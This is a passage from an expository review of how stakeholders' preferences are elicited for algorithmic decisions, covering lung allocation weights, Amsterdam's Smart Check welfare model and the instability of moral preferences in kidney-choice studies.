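Maximin chooses the smaller loan, and the other two rules choose the full loan. Maximin also requires everyone to use the same scale. Suppose the bank rescales its scores to 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so that its favourite action gets 1. The lowest score for the full loan becomes 0.50, and maximin now chooses it, although the bank's preferences haven't changed. The product and Borda rules still choose the full loan, because multiplying one stakeholder's scores by a constant multiplies every product by that constant, and Borda points depend only on the rankings.

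Vineis and colleagues' software tries several rules on past data and measures the results for accuracy, fairness, profit and so on. It then picks the rule with the best weighted average of these measures. The user has to supply the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much profit to give up for fairness.

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on data about loans and about home visits to support infants' development. In the lending test, strategies that served a single objective tended to be more accurate, while the compromise rules came closer to equal selection rates and recommended a wider variety of actions. No bank, applicant or regulator took part, so the researchers wrote the scores themselves and added random noise. When they made the stakeholders more self-interested, performance and fairness conflicted more, so the results depend partly on preferences that no actual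 stakeholder stated. The researchers also assume that stakeholders report their scores honestly.

### What the food charity adopted

412 Food Rescue now ranks recipients with an algorithm, but apparently not one in which stakeholders' models vote. Lee and colleagues built their software into the charity's records system and planned to test it in daily use. Kahng and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were using the Borda rule in the implemented system. Neither paper reports results from live donations.

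The current tool is Suggested Nonprofits, part of a software platform used by food rescue groups across North America. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, for identifying the most important data. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't had a donation recently. The article doesn't describe individual models or voting. Lee's group at UT Austin lists WeBuildAI among its current projects and is studying how to use it on a larger scale.

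Suggested Nonprofits also leaves out much of what the participants considered. Three of the eight features in WeBuildAI measured local need, through income, poverty and access to food. The tool uses only the platform's own data, because figures on food insecurity are missing for some of the areas it serves. So it can spread donations more evenly but can't deliberately send more to poorer neighbourhoods.

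Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that organisations which had previously received few donations were getting more within months of the tool's wide release. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, later wrote that deliveries to sites in the lowest quarter had doubled. Ridge works for the platform and gives no comparison group. Some sites would have been in the lowest quarter because of a temporary closure or bad luck, and their deliveries would probably have risen without the tool.

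Dispatchers still make the final choice, as they did in WeBuildAI. But the weights that determine which organisations they see first no longer come from a documented vote, and Food Rescue Hero doesn't explain who decided how to balance distance against a long wait for food.

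## Two public systems whose objectives were put to those affected

Public bodies usually leave more records than a charity, which can change its algorithm's weights without telling anyone. Two public bodies asked the people affected about a scoring system before using it. The organisation that sets the rules for organ transplants in the United States asked patients and professionals how to weigh the claims of people waiting for a lung. Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate, and tested it even though they told the city to drop it.

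### A score for donated lungs

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, software ranks the patients on the waiting list, and hospitals receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules. It used to sort patients into classes, for example by whether their hospital was inside a fixed circle around the donor's hospital. A patient just outside the circle could lose the lungs to a less urgent patient just inside it.

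In 2019 the network's lung committee began choosing the attributes for a single score that would replace the classes. Each patient would get a value between 0 and 1 for each attribute, such as medical urgency or closeness to the donor, and the score would be the weighted sum of these values. Like the food charity's algorithm, this rule needs weights but no cost ratio.

To find the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Respondents compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). For example, a patient might say that A is twice as important as B, B twice as important as C, and A four times as important as C.

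| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every column is in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

Real answers are rarely this consistent. If she had said that A was only twice as important as C, the columns would no longer all give the same weights. AHP then treats the table as a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as the weights, so multiplying them by the matrix only scales them by a number, λ (the principal eigenvalue). Here the weights would be 49, 31 and 20 per cent.

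With n attributes, λ equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is higher if they aren't. Saaty's consistency ratio is

((λ − n) / (n − 1)) / R,

where R is the average of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for random answers, about 0.58 for three attributes. By his rule of thumb, people should reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1. With A twice as important as C, λ is 3.054 and the ratio is 0.05, which is acceptable. If she had called A and C equally important, λ would be 3.217 and the ratio 0.19, which is too high.

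A low consistency ratio shows only that a person's answers agree with each other. In the lung exercise, a rating of 5 was labeled "strong". AHP treats that rating as five times the weight, even if the respondent had no multiple in mind.

### Who answered, and what they wanted

Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 196 people. Fifteen questions compared six attributes in pairs, and one more compared two kinds of efficiency. Participants who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, or 30 seconds per question.

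Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent of the participants, and patients, a category that included relatives and donors, made up 31 per cent. OPTN (2020) gives a breakdown for 57 people in the patient category, of whom only 17 per cent, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. The network's staff said that informed participation mattered more than a large sample.

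The main community results gave six groups equal influence, so about eight laboratory professionals counted as much as about 86 hospital staff. Here are those results in per cent, next to the committee's answers, an estimate of the old policy's weights, and the score the network eventually adopted.

| | Old policy | Community | Committee | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
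| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Age (under 18) | 4 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Biology (how hard the patient is to match) | 5 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Distance and other efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

For lungs from adult donors, the old policy's 4 per cent for age favoured adults over children. The committee's weight on biology is given here as 19, although Alcorn's report prints 10, because with 10 the column would add up to only 91, and figures that the committee saw a week later imply 19 or 20.

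Every group put children in the top half of its ranking. Only hospital staff put urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked previous donors highest, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Judging by the committee's minutes, the organ recovery staff may have been thinking of kidneys, since previous donors already get priority for those.

The groups also disagreed about how to balance urgency against survival. The old lung allocation score gave urgency 67 per cent of the weight and survival 33. Hospital staff preferred 56 to 44, and the "general public" group, which had only about ten people, preferred 36 to 64, almost the reverse of the old score.

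Some of the disagreement may have been about what the question meant. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, and several participants said they cared about longer periods. Committee members, who had given survival little weight, said they too would have answered differently about long-term survival. Their chair pointed out that almost every recipient lives for at least a year, so one-year survival hardly helps to choose between patients.

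### Did distance really count for 81 per cent?

RTI International, a research firm, inferred the old policy's weights from records of past rankings, much as Björkegren and colleagues did for PROGRESA. RTI estimated that distance had a weight of 81 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that the community wanted.

However, according to a footnote in Alcorn's report, the figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which might be too far to be feasible. When the distances were less extreme, distance still had the largest weight, but that weight was "far less than 81%".

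The weight depends on the range because it measures the most that an attribute can add to the score. Suppose the penalty for distance rises evenly and the analyst considers only the first 500 miles. Distance can then add at most 81 × 500/4,415, or about 9 points, compared with 19 for everything else. Its share falls to about 33 per cent, although the policy hasn't changed.

Exchange rates avoid this problem. They state how many miles closer a patient would have to be to make up for a difference in another attribute. OPTN (2020) lists them for longer distances, in nautical miles:

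| | Old policy | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less expected survival while waiting | 1.2 | 27.2 | 47 |
| One day more expected survival after transplant | 0.6 | 29.5 | 16.9 |

The contrast was real, although the 81 per cent figure exaggerates it. Under the old policy, a patient expected to die ten days sooner than another would lose the lungs if she was more than 12 miles further away. Under a policy based on the community's answers, she would have received them even if she was up to 272 miles further away.

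One committee member found these exchange rates unsettling and said the answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which would have included numbers, but chose AHP because they thought such experiments work less well with patients. AHP was not easy for patients either, and some felt they were "playing God".

### From the answers to the final weights

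The committee planned to retake the exercise on 23 October 2020. Two days earlier, its members argued about each pair of attributes and took informal polls. They preferred urgency to one-year survival by 9 votes to 3, with 2 calling them equal, and children to urgency by 13 to 1, with 1 calling them equal. The polls recorded which attribute members preferred but not by how much, so the committee could not derive weights from them.

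In the discussion, members raised considerations that a rating from 1 to 9 can't convey. One thought that a 50-year-old who loses a lung to a 14-year-old has at least had 50 years of life. Another couldn't see how to justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who was close to death. One member's hospital had lost a transplant team in a plane crash, so a surgeon's preference for nearby organs may reflect concern for safety more than efficiency.

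The network's scientific contractor then simulated different weights. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the resulting proposal to the board, and the new score took effect in March 2023.

The new score's weights are closer to the community's answers than to the committee's own. The differences in the table add up to 24 percentage points for the community and 32 for the committee, whose total is larger mostly because it had given survival only 10 per cent. Urgency and survival have equal weights, as the community had wanted. But the new score gives a quarter of its points to expected survival over five years, while the community had weighed survival over one year. Participants who had asked for a longer period in their comments arguably got more of what they wanted than the comparison of weights shows.

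The weights also leave out the shape of each scale, which the committee chose. If a patient can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the points for urgency are

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24.

Someone who would die immediately gets 25 points. Someone who can expect to live for half the year gets 4.2 points, compared with 12.5 on a linear scale. Losing a day therefore counts 25 times as much for a patient close to death as for one who will probably survive the year. The people who rated urgency against other attributes were not choosing between these two scales.

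### Five more points for distance

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, finds that early results under the new score include higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplants. But transplant rates fell at first for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, and the network raised their points in September 2023.

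In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that hospitals and organ recovery organisations were bypassing the ranking more often, and that the rise had coincided with the new score. On 20 November the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and reduce all the other weights in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the ranking easier to follow.

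The lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the score, according to a patient group's campaign page (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). The board had also heard that bypassing was already falling towards its earlier level and that the short deadline had limited the modelling (OPTN, 2025).

Five percentage points sounds like a small change, but the board also replaced the distance scale. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) give these points:

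| Distance from the donor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nautical miles | 10 | 15 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Being 1,000 miles away instead of 400 used to lower a patient's score by about 1.25 points and now lowers it by 9. Suppose two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and the nearer one, 400 miles away, is almost certain to survive the year without a transplant. The patient 1,000 miles away used to come first if she could expect to live less than about 275 days without one, but now she must expect to live less than about 102 days.

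The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. The public could comment only after the vote. Many of the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* ask the board to reverse the change. Two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida fear that older patients with fibrotic lung disease will get fewer offers. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, objects that the board cut the points for blood type O two years after raising them, without modelling the combined effect.

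The resolution also covers every other active policy that gives points for efficiency, so the board could override another organ's weights in the same way. The 2020 exercise informed the original weights but gave participants no say over later changes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was a decision classifier in the strict sense. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes a joint investigation of it by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. Welfare investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check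 would let it investigate fewer people and find more errors.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56. If the scores were real probabilities, this threshold would imply that a missed case was about 0.8 times as bad as a needless investigation.

But the training cases were not typical of real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that over half of them deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If half the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 means a probability of about 9 per cent. Using that score as the threshold then implies that missing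 a case that deserves investigation is about 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. The same threshold could therefore express two very different views of how bad a needless investigation is, depending on whether the score is read as a real probability or corrected in this way.

### Which share of false positives?

The city did think carefully about fairness. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

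| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure, which it considered mainly about efficiency.

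The false positive share divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everybody in the group, including people who should be investigated, while the false positive rate, the third measure, divides it only by those who should not be. In these data about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants deserved investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of both groups, it would have met the city's standard, but it would have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. An applicant who has done nothing wrong might reasonably care more about the difference in rates.

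### The council that said no

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. In response to the council's objections, the city used fewer variables and left out some that could introduce bias, such as age. After two more meetings, the members still did not support the project.

In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This second argument is about the balance of errors, since the rarer fraud is, the more honest applicants a model must flag to find each fraudulent one. A higher threshold might have addressed that argument, but the objection about fundamental rights would apply at any threshold.

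The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project and thought council members feared another scandal. They had reason to, since the Dutch government had used an algorithm in a child benefits system that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

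### What the pilot found

The first tests, in 2022, confirmed some of the council's fears. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

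To correct the gap between nationalities, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave people with non-Western nationalities less weight among those who had deserved investigation and more weight among those who had not. The false positive shares became almost equal, but the share of wrong flags now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew.

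The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding cases that deserved investigation. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. An enforcement employee checked each flag before any full investigation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, so some wrongly flagged applicants would not have been fully investigated.

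Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may partly explain the reversal. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, a relative gap of 22 per cent. Two groups with identical risks would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance if wrongful flags were more common. De Koning said only that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating.

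He and others wanted about another year to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications as before, with the same bias the city had measured in their decisions.

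### No way to reject every option

In *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* (2020), Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi criticize preference elicitation because people who choose between the options they are given have no way to reject them all.

In AHP, the size of this problem can be calculated. A respondent who thinks that having donated an organ should earn no priority for a lung cannot give previous donation a weight of zero, because she can rate each of the other five attributes at most 9 times as important. If her answers are consistent, previous donation still gets at least 1/(1 + 5 × 9), or 2.2 per cent, of the total weight.

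The lung committee got round this because it controlled its own meeting. In the poll on urgency against previous donation, 10 of the 15 votes were for removing the priority for previous donors, which was not one of the original choices. The 196 participants in the public exercise could suggest that only in a comment, which wouldn't affect the weights. Even the committee's poll did not settle the matter, since the new score gave previous donors 5 per cent.

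Rejecting every option makes less sense in lung allocation, because any donated lung has to go to someone and some rule must decide who. In Amsterdam, "no model" was a real option, and the Participation Council could choose it because it met officials in person and wrote letters instead of filling in a questionnaire. But the city didn't have to accept its answer. Robertson and Salehi's criticism therefore covers only part of the problem. Adding "none of these" to a survey, as Dennison and colleagues did by including "no screening" as an option, lets people refuse, but those building the system can still go ahead.

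A refusal also has to be compared with what happens next. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw the cancellation as a decision to return to a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. She wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and its distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. That would have been a different objective, which the city could not have elicited by asking whether Smart Check was fair.

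The council changed the model's inputs but not its purpose. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* gives two other main examples from the city. Residents with mobility impairments helped design a route planner, and residents discussed the values for a general vision of AI. None of the three descriptions mentions residents changing what a system was meant to optimise, although the route planner adapts to each user's needs. Three examples chosen by the city can't show how often participation changes an objective. But they are consistent with the guidelines, which describe residents' input as something that can change an algorithm's variables or shape broader policy.

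The guidelines credit the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but don't mention that it asked the city to stop. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the pilot ended. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Until a new arrangement was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent recipients, but no ordinance would require it to.

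## Why the same person gives different answers

The public exercise on lung allocation recorded each participant's priorities once, as most elicitation does. That is enough only if people would give the same answers a week later. In two studies of kidney allocation, people who were asked the same questions repeatedly often changed their answers to the hard ones. Answers also depend on the form of the question. Researchers have barely studied either problem with decision classifiers, so most of the evidence comes from choices about patients and money.

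### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. They could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, three that the researchers expected to be controversial and three that they didn't. They varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

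In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B would gain 20. A also had more elderly dependants and a healthier weight, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants chose A 63 per cent of the time.

For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they saw the pair).

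Stability runs from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 per cent, and so a response instability of 20 per cent.

In the larger study, average instability was 12 to 14 per cent for the controversial pairs and at most 1 per cent for the others. In the smaller study, only one pair was controversial, and its instability was 10 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range of about 10 to 18 per cent. Instability varied much more between individuals. Some split their answers evenly between the two patients, and only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

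Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6).

Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate the weight they put on each feature, then used those weights to score every patient. Among the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43). A random utility model predicts this pattern, although the researchers didn't vary the gap experimentally. This instability makes elicitation harder, because answers to close calls reveal the most about where a person's threshold lies.

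### Response stability and model stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger study of the same kind in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Each patient now had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Average response instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

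Repeated pairs show whether answers change, but not whether a person's general priorities do. To measure those, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models for two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

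If the two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability is 1 when the predictions are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It tended to fall slightly as the time between sessions grew (the correlation was −0.12).

Models of a person's separate sessions can disagree even if the person's priorities stay the same, because 60 answers can't determine a model exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with simulated participants who each applied one fixed rule throughout. Models fitted to their separate sessions agreed on 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 per cent for real participants in the larger study. So about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could come from fitting models to so few answers.

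Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person from different sessions. But each model in the comparison between people used all of a person's sessions, so it had much less fitting error. With one session per person, agreement between different people would probably have been lower.

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models predict unstable participants. They divided participants at the median of each measure, which put 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 80 per cent of the time,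 even a perfect model of their priorities will be wrong the other 20 per cent.

### Choosing, pricing and framing

People can also contradict themselves when the type of question changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The average payoff is about $3.95 for each. Participants chose between the bets in several such pairs, and later priced each bet separately. Of 173 people, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

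The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus more on the size of the prize. If they had already held a value for each bet, both methods should have produced the same ranking. Results like this led to the theory of constructed preferences, which *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises. In this theory, people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind.

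Naming a cost ratio is like pricing, and comparing two classifiers is like choosing. A doctor might say that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then choose between classifiers as if it were 4 times as bad. This is an extrapolation, because none of the subjects in Ali and colleagues' study could confidently name a figure to compare with their choices. The closest evidence involving an algorithm comes from 412 Food Rescue, where the rules an employee wrote gave different weights to poverty and travel time than her comparisons did.

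Even the same type of question can get different answers if the numbers are presented differently. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 per cent refused. When told that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, 21 per cent refused. By the threshold formula, refusing to discharge someone with a 20 per cent risk implies a cost ratio of at least 4. The change in wording therefore nearly doubled the share of clinicians who seemed to have such a ratio.

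A risk score could easily guide that decision, but the clinicians were judging one patient, not a classifier's total errors. A similar effect of counts and rates on people reading a confusion matrix has not yet been tested. There is reason to expect one, since classifier B looks much better against A in percentages within each group than in counts. Kanwal and Tran also cite the finding that people favour a treatment more when its results are described as survival instead of mortality. B can likewise be described as catching 90 per cent of cancers or missing 10 per cent. Some of Ali and colleagues' subjects wanted rates next to the counts, which would at least stop the designer from choosing one frame for them.

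### What flipped answers do to a cost ratio

Suppose a doctor answers 20 questions, and each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what she intends. On average, two answers will be wrong, and the chance that all 20 are as intended is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. With an error rate of 6 per cent per answer, that chance would be 29 per cent, and with 20 per cent it would be 1 per cent.

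The effect on the cost ratio is smaller than this suggests, because the halving search that Ali and colleagues used can tolerate many mistakes. In each round, the software checks the four answers from the lowest pair of thresholds to the highest, and the first answer that favours the lower threshold decides which interval it keeps. If none does, or only the last, it keeps the upper half. The last answer in each round, 5 of the 20 in total, therefore never affects the result. If the doctor correctly prefers 0.25 to 0.5 in the first round, her choice between 0 and 0.25 doesn't matter either. Some other mistakes are harmless because the intervals overlap, so the wrong one can still contain her threshold.

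If a flip makes the search discard the interval containing the true threshold, the search ends at the wrong one. For example, a juror who accepts Blackstone's ratio has a threshold of 0.91. If she mistakenly says that she prefers 0.25 to 0.5, the search keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5. Even if she makes no more mistakes, the search ends at 0.48, which implies a cost ratio of about 1 instead of 0.1.

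The doctor in the earlier example, whose threshold is 0.125 and whose ratio is 7, is less vulnerable to a single flip. After the opening round, one flip can't move her estimated ratio outside 6.1 to 8.1. But if she wrongly prefers 0.063 to 0.125 in the third round and then 0.031 to 0.063 in the fourth, these two flips give her an estimated ratio of 20.

With a flip rate of 10 per cent, and risks spread evenly as before, her final interval contains or touches her true threshold 83 per cent of the time. This figure is higher because her threshold is exactly one of those the search compares. For a doctor with a threshold of 0.3, it is 57 per cent. Both are far above 12 per cent, but a constant flip rate is unrealistic, because people are less stable on close calls and the search moves towards close calls. One changed answer in the last round is enough to produce the difference between the two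 most common thresholds in Ali and colleagues' study.

### Asking again

The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and use the majority answer. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 majorities match what the doctor intended is then 57 per cent, and the doctor has to answer 60 questions instead of 20. Asking each question five times raises that chance to 84 per cent but requires 100 answers.

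Repeating a question helps least where people's answers are most unstable. If two options are so close that someone picks the wrong one 49 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers is still wrong 48.5 per cent of the time. Repeating questions on different days is better, because a passing mood could affect every answer in one session. But only 132 of Keswani and colleagues' 1,227 participants completed all five sessions, and those who stay may be unusually patient or consistent.

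A noise model, such as the random utility model, makes better use of the same answers. No answer permanently discards part of the range, so one odd answer has less influence. But the estimate can be wrong if the model misdescribes how people make mistakes. The logistic formula does not allow for people who settle hard choices in a systematic way, and neither does Hiranandani and colleagues' assumption that people err only on near-ties. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when undecided, then estimated their weights assuming ordinary logistic noise. When the simulated people settled hard choices by picking the option most similar to themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own characteristics. On a typical decision, the learned rule lost only 2.6 per cent of the possible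 range of value, but on the worst one it lost 39 per cent. More questions of the same kind would not remove this bias.

Active question choice uses the answers so far to pick the most informative next question, as the halving search does. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested it against random questions in simulations of up to 50 comparisons. When people's weights changed after ten answers, with only five features, the better of two active methods soon recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because earlier answers had determined which questions to ask.

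The type of noise mattered too. The better active method kept its advantage when people had fixed weights and made random mistakes in comparing the options. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it helped only if the variation was small. An analyst rarely knows in advance which kind of noise to expect. She might find out by mixing some random and repeated questions into an active search, though this would make the search slightly less efficient.

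### Letting people say they are undecided

Most pairwise comparisons force a choice. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 122 people 15 questions about who should get a kidney. About half had to choose a patient, and the others could also say "flip a coin". In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83 per cent of the votes. In the other group, people chose the coin 30 per cent of the time. The popular patient's share in that group is 89 per cent if those answers are ignored and 77 per cent if each counts as half a vote for each patient, so neither correction reproduces the result from forced choices.

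Forcing a choice can also exaggerate small differences. When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A model trained on the forced answers would make one extra drink a week look like a strong reason to deny someone a kidney.

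McElfresh and colleagues wrote several indecision models, each with a different reason for choosing the coin. In the simplest, people are undecided when the options are close. If u is the difference in value between options X and Y, choosing X has a score of u, choosing Y has a score of −u, and the coin has a fixed score λ. The probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its score, so

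P(coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(u) + exp(−u)).

With λ = 1, a person chooses the coin 55 per cent of the time when u is 0.5, but only 12 per cent when u is 3. In the other models, people are undecided because both options are good, neither is good enough, or each is better in some respect. The researchers fitted these models to the answers of 106 other people who had used the coin at least once. No single model was the best fit for everyone. The closeness model fitted best for 29 of them, and the model in which both options are good fitted best for 22.

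The reason someone is undecided affects what we can infer about their cost ratio. Suppose a doctor can't decide between classifiers A and B, which have equal total costs at a ratio of 5. If she is undecided whenever their total costs differ by less than 60 units (with a false positive costing 1), her ratio must be between 3 and 7. A forced choice would have shown only whether her ratio was above or below 5. But if she is undecided because she considers both classifiers unacceptable, we can't infer anything about her ratio from her answer. A better questionnaire would therefore offer "too close to call" and "neither is acceptable" as separate answers.

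In Flanigan and Si's simulations, using reports of indecision made learning much faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 when the analyst discarded the undecided answers. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to avoid effort. Someone who did so on every question would leave the analyst with no ratio.

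### Choosing for every ratio that fits

The analyst could also stop looking for a single ratio. Robust optimisation keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the answers, then picks the option whose worst result across that set is best:

choose x to maximise the minimum of value(x, w), over all weights w that fit the answers.

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for decisions such as how to allocate housing to homeless people. Each answer rules out some weights. To allow for mistakes, a person who says she prefers X to Y may actually value X less by up to some amount ε, as long as the ε's for all her answers add up to no more than a fixed limit. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) also covers a limit on the share of wrong answers, which suits people who occasionally make large errors. A limit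 on the total size of errors is better suited to mistakes between options of nearly equal value.

It is difficult to decide how many wrong answers to allow for. With 20 answers and a flip rate of 10 per cent, more than two will be wrong about a third of the time. A limit of four is enough 96 per cent of the time, but it leaves a wider range of possible weights and so leads to a more cautious choice.

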